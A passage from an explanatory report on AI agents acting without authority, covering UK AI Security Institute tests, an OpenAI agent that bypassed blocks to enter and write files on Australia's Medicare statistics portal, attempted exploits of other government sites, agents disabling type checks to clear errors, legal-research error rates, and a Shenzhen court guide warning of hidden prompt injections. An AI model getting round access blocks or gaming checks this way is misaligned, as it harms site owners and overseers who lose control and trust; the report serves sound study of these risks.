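The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, avoided that problem by running the agents itself, so the total number of runs is known. The Next Web reports that the institute logged 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8.2% of runs, though the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 14% if the runs were independent. The institute deliberately made the conditions permissive, giving agents more room to overstep than a careful office would. The test can therefore show that agents will take unsanctioned actions on real systems, but not how often they would do so in a benefits office with restricted accounts.

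| Source | What it counted | Out of | Why this is not a rate for office use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 221 broken constraints or instructions | 547 confirmed failures | Sessions without a reported failure are missing |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 698 incidents | More than 183,000 public transcripts | People chose which transcripts to publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 runs with an unsanctioned action | 122 test runs | Conditions were permissive on purpose |

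Calculating an office rate would require counting all the tasks an agent did, including the uneventful ones, and reliably finding the unauthorised acts among them. Finding those acts is harder than counting the tasks. The developer with the oversized database noticed nothing for six months, and if an agent quietly closes a review, there may never be a complaint. All three counts could therefore miss acts that did no visible damage.

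The programming incidents are also getting old, as the latest date from January 2026. Reports of agents losing track of earlier instructions or of the state of the work fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that the fall may be due to models that can work from longer texts, but the reports do not record model versions consistently enough to confirm this.

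### Access control, training or instructions

In its note on the gym booking, the Australian Signals Directorate names over-optimisation, ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that make unsafe actions more likely. It does not rank them. They act at different points, because an unauthorised operation requires both an attempt and a system that accepts it:

P(unauthorised operation) = P(attempt) × P(system accepts it | attempt)

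Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and the office later finds two unauthorised suspensions. The agent may have attempted only those two, or it may have attempted twenty and been refused eighteen times. The office sees the same two suspensions either way, but an agent that made twenty attempts is far more inclined to overstep its authority.

Poor access control explains why an unauthorised attempt succeeds. In the gym case, the software blocked the agent wherever it checked whose account was involved and let it through at the one operation without a check. In the customer-service tests, agents also made far more forbidden changes in airline systems that enforced no rules than in retail systems that did. Weak checks do not explain why the agent tried to cancel a stranger's place, and they explain even less why an agent carries on after a refusal.

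Many people blame training for agents' attempts to act without authority. Developers train agents on tasks and reward them for finishing, so a model may learn to treat a limit as one more obstacle. Al Hasan and Biswas classify 22.3% of their incidents as cases where an agent pursued a substitute for the real goal, such as making an error message disappear. In one case, an agent told to repair mismatched data types instead disabled the code that checked them. They classify 44.6% as cases where an agent put the task ahead of the user's constraints, and some incidents fall into both groups.

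These labels describe how the behaviour looked. The public reports rarely record what the agent did internally, and none describes how a developer trained the model. When the researchers examined 15 incidents more closely, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. Training that rewards completing tasks is a plausible cause and fits the customer-service test that gave full credit to a rule-breaking agent, but the fault reports cannot confirm it.

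Experiments give better, though limited, support for unclear instructions as a cause. In the study of overeager agents described earlier, Claude Code overstepped more often when its instructions did not state what the user had authorised. Graham Barlow of TechRadar, quoted by The Next Web, draws a similar lesson from the Melbourne case, writing that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating." He now ends his instructions by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible.

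But the developer who wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code" was clear, and so was the one who selected "no". Vague wording cannot be the main cause of the paper's incidents, because the largest category consists of broken explicit instructions. It may still matter elsewhere, since the incidents it causes may be reported less often. A user who realises that an order was vague may just rewrite it, whereas one whose agent ignores a plain order has a strong reason to file a report.

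The evidence is strongest for access control, but it covers only whether unauthorised attempts succeed. Clear limits reduced attempts in at least one experiment but failed to prevent them in many reported cases. How much training contributes to the remaining attempts is still largely guesswork.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same tasks and changing one thing at a time. Some tasks should be impossible to finish within the agent's authority, so that stopping is the correct result. Testers would have to record the attempts the system blocked as well as those that succeeded.

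| Suspected cause | What the testers change | Attempts, if the suspicion is right | Completed acts, if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor access control | Enforce the limit in software as well as in the written instructions | Little change | Fall sharply |
| Unclear instructions | State the limit explicitly | Fall | Fall |
| Reward for finishing | Train a copy of the model to stop and report when it reaches a limit | Fall, even where instructions were already clear | Fall |

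The tasks that cannot be finished lawfully also help test whether training to finish tasks drives the unauthorised attempts. If it does, the attempts should become more common when the permitted way is closed, even if the instructions and access rights stay the same. An office can vary the instructions and access rights itself, but only a developer, or a researcher with a model that can be retrained, can vary the training.

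Real incidents could provide some of the same evidence if the logs recorded the refused commands, who made each request, and the full text the model was working from when it acted. Without that text, an investigator can't tell whether an agent lost an instruction or ignored it. Al Hasan and Biswas classify 89 of their incidents as failures to keep track of the work or of earlier constraints, but fault reports seldom include the text needed to confirm this classification.

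Suppose the benefits agent suspends a payment, and the log shows that the model's context at the time included the sentence "only the designated officer may suspend payments". The instruction was already clear, so rewording it would probably achieve little. The office would do better to remove the agent's permission to suspend payments.

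## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website without authorisation. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare and welfare payments, runs the site. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

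On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case to parliament, and Information Age compiled a timeline from them.

### From a research question to an intrusion

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at a New York press conference (*Press conference*, 2026) that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. When the agent was repeatedly blocked, it tried other ways to get the information and reached non-public parts of the portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

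OpenAI later told Services Australia in an email that the model had not needed a private account or password for the intrusion. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or set up continuing access.

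These were a company's findings about its own agent. Eight days after the email, Services Australia was still reviewing its logs to check that the agent had done nothing else. A briefing for the minister that day said there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information, credentials "or data". "Or data" was wrong or badly chosen, since the email had already described the agent reading internal files. When Albanese announced the incident, he said that no personal information was believed to be involved but that investigations were continuing.

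Albanese dated the research task to 18 June, and the timeline puts the intrusion at about four to five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. These dates are consistent because it was then late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. The announcement came on 23 September New York time, which was 24 September in Australia.

### Delays at OpenAI and in Canberra

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
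|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
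| 17 September | The agency briefs the minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only later, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It had begun that review after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. After finding the intrusion, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia.

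According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited to inform the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have informed them much sooner, even with partial information.

The portal stayed online until 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. The delay mattered even though the agent had apparently taken nothing sensitive. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so someone malicious might have found the same weakness in the meantime.

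OpenAI sent its email to an address for cyber security tips from the public. The agency's security team saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The team began validating the flaw after the weekend, confirmed it on Tuesday and rated the incident's impact "low". The agency took the portal offline half an hour after informing the Australian Signals Directorate.

The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said the agency had first worked to verify the problem, limit it and search for further activity. That order of work is sensible for a software flaw, and the email had described a "security vulnerability". But it delayed word to the AI Safety Institute, which heard about the country's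 first incident of this kind on a Saturday afternoon, after a minister's representative asked whether anyone had told it.

The documents also show that on 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI planned to disclose the breach, and that McDonald said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. This does not prove that anyone held back the announcement. Albanese said the government had released the facts as soon as it could.

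OpenAI was responsible for most of the 92 days that passed before his office knew. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more before it sent the email. The other nine passed inside the government. The government had not detected the intrusion itself, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the email.

### How the stages fit the four failures

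| Stage | Classification |
|---|---|
| OpenAI asks for research on medicine spending | No failure; the request was harmless and the agent apparently understood it |
| The agent meets blocks | No failure; the blocks mark the limit of its authority |
| It gets round the blocks | Unauthorised operation |
| It reads non-public files | Data breach |
| It writes a test file to the server | Unauthorised operation |

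This case is mainly one of unauthorised operation, because the agent first went wrong when it was refused and looked for another way to reach its goal. Nothing suggests that it misread the request, since it kept looking for the information OpenAI wanted. It was not an off-procedure action, because no statutory procedure governed OpenAI's research.

Albanese summarised the task without quoting the instructions, so it is unclear from his account whether OpenAI had told the agent to stop if it was blocked. If so, the agent also broke an explicit instruction. Either way, it lacked authority, because only the Australian government could allow someone into the closed parts of its server. The flaw let the agent do something that nobody with authority had allowed, as the missing check did in the Melbourne gym's booking software.

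As far as anyone has found, the files the agent read held no patient records, but they were not public and the agent had no lawful basis for reading them. The test file is less serious, though it is hard to see why a question about spending would require writing anything to a government server.

### An outside agent and an office's own agent

The Australian government was the injured party. It had not bought the agent, given it a task or set its permissions. OpenAI had developed the model and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products. The company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation.

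A public body that deploys its own agent could end up in OpenAI's position. Suppose a benefits office asks its agent to confirm that a claimant started work on 4 July, and the agent looks for the date on her employer's website. If the site blocks the agent and the agent gets in anyway, the employer is harmed and the office has to explain what happened. Limiting what the agent can do in the office's own register would not prevent this, because the weakness is in the employer's website. The Medicare case shows that this can happen even when the task is harmless.

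The office might also struggle to find out what its agent did. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the hearing that its wider review of agent behaviour covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. An office has far fewer runs to check, but it needs a record of its agent's actions on other people's websites as well as in its own files.

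This case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do the same. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents (agents that take actions their users did not intend). Dividing that figure by billions of runs could understate the risk, because many of the runs may have had no internet access and one organisation may have had several incidents. The useful figure would be the share of tasks in which an agent meets a refusal and tries to get past it. That share would also need to be measured again in a product with its safeguards switched on.

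Other developers' models may also behave differently. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none.

Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, because other people could use agents to attack them deliberately. The advice is sound. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Gallagher has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. But following the advice would also mean that the injured party pays for protection against a risk that OpenAI's own testing helped to create. The flaw in the portal explains how the agent got in, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet.

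### Attempts on other government sites

By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites. In September, Albanese had named three besides the Medicare portal: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the activity on those three appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

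Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI behaviour, found a less innocent sequence of actions at the AIHW. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases, found in the public records of a service that scans web addresses, in which agents failed to get data by normal means and then tried to exploit security weaknesses. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adds two more cases from a Portuguese web archive.

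| Target | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No evidence of success |
| Data USA, a non-government site offering US government data | 28 May | No evidence of success |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Apparently failed |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Failed; the department reported no effect on its services |
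| AIHW | 20–21 June | Attempts blocked; agents obtained a public file from another server |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the agents bypassed the AIHW's controls on automated visitors but exposed no non-public data. Marles was therefore right about what they obtained, but bypassing those controls was not "entirely normal".

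According to Information Age's timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the AIHW before it turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June, but Cable and colleagues date the attempts they found to 20–21 June. Time zones cannot explain a gap of more than a day, so agents most likely tried the AIHW more than once.

The evidence linking these attempts to OpenAI also varies. Cable and colleagues connect the AIHW and Data USA cases to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but they do not confidently attribute the Canadian case to OpenAI. In the Canadian case, only 13 of 899 requests carried an attack, and the agents seemed to be looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

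At the Department of Education, agents made more than 200,000 requests while apparently answering a question about school counsellors and harassment in four states. The question matches one in a public test of how well agents find obscure facts, which suggests that the agents were being scored on getting the answer. That makes it more plausible that training or testing that rewards success caused such behaviour. The recorded activity also escalated from simple look-ups in November 2025 to ways round access limits in March and attempted hacking in May and June. Cable and colleagues say this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. They are less sure that the November activity came from the same agents.

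OpenAI has also disclosed milder cases in the United States. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI's models retrieved public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, with no sign that the sites were compromised. At the Census Bureau, the models used developer credentials found online to reach data that was already public. Using someone else's credentials is an unauthorised action, but this was not a data breach because the data was not protected.

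Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining non-public information in either set of records. Those records are incomplete, and the researchers say they cannot rule out successful attempts by other means. Their list of attempts does not include the Medicare intrusion, which succeeded.

### The rapid review and the planned law

When Albanese announced the breach, he also announced a review of how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents. His department led the review with the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others. On 10 November he released its 18 recommendations and said the government accepted them all. The government has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report makes clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". That claim is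 hard to check without the report, and it fits poorly with the government's failure to notice the intrusion.

Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date.

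The government intends to set up a new AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

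A deadline that started when a company became aware of an incident could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the intrusion or the nine days inside the government. Existing breach-notification duties such as the GDPR's would probably not have covered the incident, because they apply to personal data.

The review also recommended considering changes to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Such an offence could avoid a difficulty with the existing computer crimes discussed in the gym case, which require proof that a person knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff may not have known until August what their agent had done in June.

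Whether OpenAI broke any existing law has not been publicly tested. In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. By November Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* had reported that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. It also says the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the absence of charges is weak evidence that no offence occurred.

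The timetable for legislation is also uncertain. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing a September report by the broadcaster ABC, said the government planned to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. A late-November article in Information Age still gave 2027 as the expected date for dedicated AI safety legislation. The proposed offence, as described so far, covers companies that develop models, so it would apparently not apply to a benefits office whose purchased agent broke into an employer's website.

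## Agents in courts and law firms

Law firms use agents to prepare much of what goes into a court filing, and courts have begun to use them for routine work on cases. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing systems into five groups: legal research, litigation, regulatory compliance, advice and transactions, and administration. Many of these systems are research prototypes that simulate trials or predict judgments, so the survey is a better guide to what people are building than to what firms use every day.

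In a law firm, an agent typically receives an instruction and a client's file, then prepares a document for a lawyer to review. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes an example in which the agent reads a company's contracts before a takeover and reports which ones restrict a change of owner. Agents can also track deadlines. The experimental system in Geng and Liu's *Parthenon Law* (2026) calculates them from a catalogue of legal time limits and holiday calendars instead of relying on the model's memory.

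Courts can use agents to serve documents (deliver them formally to the parties), enter case data and answer simple queries. These examples come from *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the use of agent technology in the judicial field"), which Meng and Liu (2026) drafted for Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court and its university partners.

### From instruction to filing

Suppose the claimant whose payment the benefits office suspended hires a solicitor to challenge the decision. The court must receive her claim within 28 days of the date on the office's letter. The solicitor asks her firm's agent to prepare the claim, file it once she has signed it, and serve it on the office.

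| Step | Possible error | When it becomes hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Record the deadline | The agent counts from the day the claimant opened the letter | When the 28 days end; a late claim needs the court's permission |
| Research the law | It cites a case that does not exist | When the firm files the claim; the solicitor then has to explain herself to the court |
| Assemble the exhibits | It includes the solicitor's note on the weak points of the case | When the office's lawyers open the note |
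| Serve the claim | It uses the office's old address | When the time for service runs out |
| Enter the case data | The court's own agent records the wrong date of service | When the court acts on that date, for example by ruling against a party for not replying |

An agent that can file and send documents itself removes several of the points at which the solicitor might have noticed a mistake.

The solicitor's note is privileged, meaning the client can withhold it from the other side and the court because it is part of her confidential legal advice. Sending it by accident does not always end that protection. In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent it and to correct it promptly. In England, an opponent who inspects a privileged document sent by mistake needs the court's permission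 to use it. A firm that let an agent send exhibits nobody had opened might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. Even if it succeeded, the office's lawyers would still know where the claimant's case was weak.

### Documents the opponent wrote

In litigation, an agent reads material from the opposing side. A benefits office also receives letters from strangers, but an opponent in court has a direct interest in the agent getting the case wrong, and a lawyer cannot refuse to read the opponent's evidence. Meng and Liu warn that parties may use their case materials to mislead a court's agent, including by hiding prompt injections in images, audio or scans, which an ordinary text filter would miss.

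An opponent can also mislead an agent by accident. If the other side's brief cites a case that a chatbot invented, an agent may treat the case as real and repeat it. An agent with long-term memory could carry the invented case into other files, which Meng and Liu call "chronic pollution". The agent can avoid this by looking up every case in a legal database before relying on it.

Courts already have trouble with false law in the documents before them. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Its entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal from May 2026, lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI. The appeal court reversed the judgment.

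### Fabricated citations

Invented citations are the best-documented failure of AI in legal work. The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, where a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin counts ten of these decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One had done the research, and the other had signed the papers without checking it.

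The English High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a council. In a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps.

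The number of known cases has grown quickly since then. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Charlotin's database held 712 decisions in December 2025. A copy from late May 2026 held 1,522, and Vaquill AI (2026) reports 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The running total can't show such a fall, because it only goes up and may include older decisions that Charlotin found late.

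The database covers only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. National counts also depend on which cases they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases by late October. According to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could write.

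Many AI errors in court filings involve real cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. People without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the US cases.

#### Sanctions in 2026

Penalties vary widely. In May a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) reports that a large firm in an Alabama case paid more than $55,000 towards its opponent's legal fees, and that a federal prosecutor resigned after filing a brief with fabricated quotations.

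A client can also lose a case because of a lawyer's false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He kept filing false citations after the court had warned him, including in his explanation for the earlier ones. In February the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which ended the case without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

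#### Chatbots and agents in these cases

Most of these incidents appear to involve ordinary chatbots. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and litigants most often used mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. However, the tool is often unknown, and only six of the 50 newest entries in the May copy of Charlotin's database identify it. The tools listed in those six are chatbots, Google's AI and the research service Fastcase.

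Courts do not always use the word "agent" as this report does. In October 2026 a US appeal court blamed a Mississippi judge's faulty order on the judge "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". The judge had said only that a law clerk used a generative AI tool. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) reports that a crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, and that the Guardian understands the case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

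The counts show that many lawyers file AI-written text without reading the cases it cites, which would be just as dangerous if the text came from an agent. They don't measure how often agents invent citations, because none of these cases clearly involves an agent that researched a point, wrote the document and filed it.

### Error rates in legal research

The best-known error rates for commercial legal research tools range from 17% to 33% of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) takes these figures from a 2025 journal article by Magesh and colleagues, who had released their results in 2024. The tools they tested produced false statements even though they search a legal database before answering. The error rates are now too old to describe current products.

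*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with a stricter measure. Practising lawyers wrote its 413 questions about US law, each with a reference answer and a list of what a correct answer must contain. The test covered thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026, working as agents with web search and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and all its source links passed a check.

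| Model | Fully correct, as an agent | Partial credit, as an agent | Fully correct, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

Every model did much better legal research with tools than from memory, but more searches did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% of questions fully right, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. Agents also did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities, some of which conflicted (20.4%, against 29.9% on other questions). This matters in court because each side usually has some authority in its favour.

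One sample question is whether a haulage company can stop paying for leased trailers that no longer keep their cargo cold. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight real authorities but missed one of the twelve required points. Kimi K2.6 made all twelve points but cited nothing. Both answers failed, though a lawyer could probably fix either one faster than write one from scratch.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a trial with three lawyers, it agreed with their majority view on 87.4% of the individual requirements, while pairs of lawyers agreed with each other on 83.4%. This makes a large grading error unlikely, but it does not show that the model grades better than a lawyer, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. The results can't be compared with the 17–33% range, because an answer can be incomplete without containing anything false, and the test did not cover the commercial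 products.

### Tests on whole legal tasks

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a test of longer assignments in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Introducing Harvey’s Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task copies the way large firms assign work, with an instruction, a client's file and a document to produce for review. A task counts as complete only if the document meets every criterion. Three organisations have published results on tasks that Harvey keeps private.

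| Tester | Date in 2026 | Best model | Tasks completed | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Models from several families, averaged |
| Artificial Analysis | July | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Vals AI | November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged |

Probably only part of the rise from 7% to 27% reflects real progress. The testers used different software around the models and different graders, and Harvey removed 17 impossible criteria before the November run. The set-up can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5 led in July, but its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, completed only 5% of the tasks in November, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

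Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 35 independent criteria would meet all of them on about 27% of its tasks, so an agent can have a low completion rate even if its drafts are mostly right. A lawyer could fix such a draft quickly if she knew what was missing. None of the three testers reports how human lawyers score on the same tasks, so it is unclear how far below normal practice 27% is.

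Geng and Liu ran agents 12,510 times on Harvey's test to see what went wrong. The strongest ordinary set-up completed about one task in eight. The agents lost facts, figures and dates from long files, left out required sections, and claimed to have covered sources they had not opened. When Geng and Liu added written procedures and automatic checks, the share of criteria met rose by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They designed these additions themselves and improved them using failures on the same test, so the gain could be smaller on new work.

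*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) also found that completion was 1.5 percentage points higher in runs where agents checked a draft and then revised it. That is a sizeable difference, given that the best model's completion rate was 7.1%. This is a correlation, and it may arise because better models check their work more often.

These tasks end when the agent hands over a document, so they don't test whether it meets a filing deadline or serves the right party. J1-Eval, the Chinese test mentioned earlier, is closer to a court case because its agents take part in simulated civil and criminal hearings (*Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning*, 2026).

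### How far a lawyer's signature protects

The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it. Under Rule 11 in US federal courts, her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports the arguments. She cannot pass this duty to an assistant or a program. Courts can punish her for breaking the rule, but it prevents errors only if she checks the work.

Recent cases show that a lawyer's signature on a filing does not guarantee that the lawyer checked it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a ruling against a New York lawyer who swore that she had manually checked her citations. The court found this obviously false, because a check would have exposed the invented cases, and fined her $2,500. The fined Louisiana lawyer's own law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first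 draft and warned him. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his login for the court's filing system. They filed papers under his name that he had not written, read or authorised. An agent with a lawyer's login could do the same even if the lawyer had no bad intent, and the typed signature would look the same as on a document the lawyer had read.

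Checking citations also finds only some of an agent's errors. Claude Opus 4.8 cited 8.6 authorities per answer in the research test, so at ten minutes each a lawyer could read them in about an hour and a half. That would expose an invented case or a false quotation, but not necessarily a case the agent missed, and omissions are common. Across all thirteen models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one central point, while only 4.3% met every requirement and failed only because of a bad source link. To find what is missing, the lawyer has to repeat part of the research, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

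Last-minute work makes even a simple check difficult. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented citations. The judge fined only two of them, because the third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility. An agent that finishes a brief an hour before the deadline would put its supervising lawyer in much the same position.

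An agent can record the wrong deadline or email a privileged note without a lawyer signing anything, so requiring a signature does not prevent these errors. The firm is responsible for them, and the claimant might later recover money from it, but she would still have lost the chance to challenge the suspension.

### The Shenzhen guide

Shenzhen's courts have used language models to assist judges since 2023, and in 2026 they adopted a system of several cooperating agents. The May 2026 guide draws on that experience. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the University of Hong Kong and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data helped write it. The guide names four risks and sets four bans that closely match them.

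| Risk | Example | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Judges hand over core judicial powers | A judge orders an agent to "generate the judgment" and skips the fact-finding and legal reasoning | Agents may not decide cases, approve steps or offer suggested judgments |
| Someone corrupts the agent's task | A party hides an instruction in a scanned document | No unchecked data, and in principle no raw case documents as direct input |
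| The agent departs from procedure | A tool appears to complete a task but breaks the rules for handling cases | Only tools on an approved list, with a record of every use |
| The system gets out of control | An agent with high-level access wrongly triggers an important step in a case | No bypassing of network isolation, access limits, logs or automatic stops |

The guide begins with judges because of the concern that core judicial powers will become "hollow". A judge may still sign every judgment while an agent weighs the evidence. The guide therefore requires a person to confirm each key decision along the way, and the software to block requests for a one-click conclusion.

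Unlike most of the general risk lists discussed at the start, the guide has a separate heading for departures from procedure. It also ties an agent's permissions to the user's identity, job and case, and requires courts to clear the agent's memory after each task. An agent working for one judge should therefore be unable to open another judge's files.

The ban on raw case documents will be hard to apply because the facts must be extracted from a party's evidence before an agent can work with them. If a language model extracts them, it will also process any instructions hidden in the evidence, so the same problem occurs at an earlier step. If clerks do it, the court loses much of the time it hoped to save. An agent could still influence a judge through its summaries, as it could a benefits officer. The guide sets no penalties and gives no figures on how well the restrictions work in Shenzhen.

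### Court guidance in other countries

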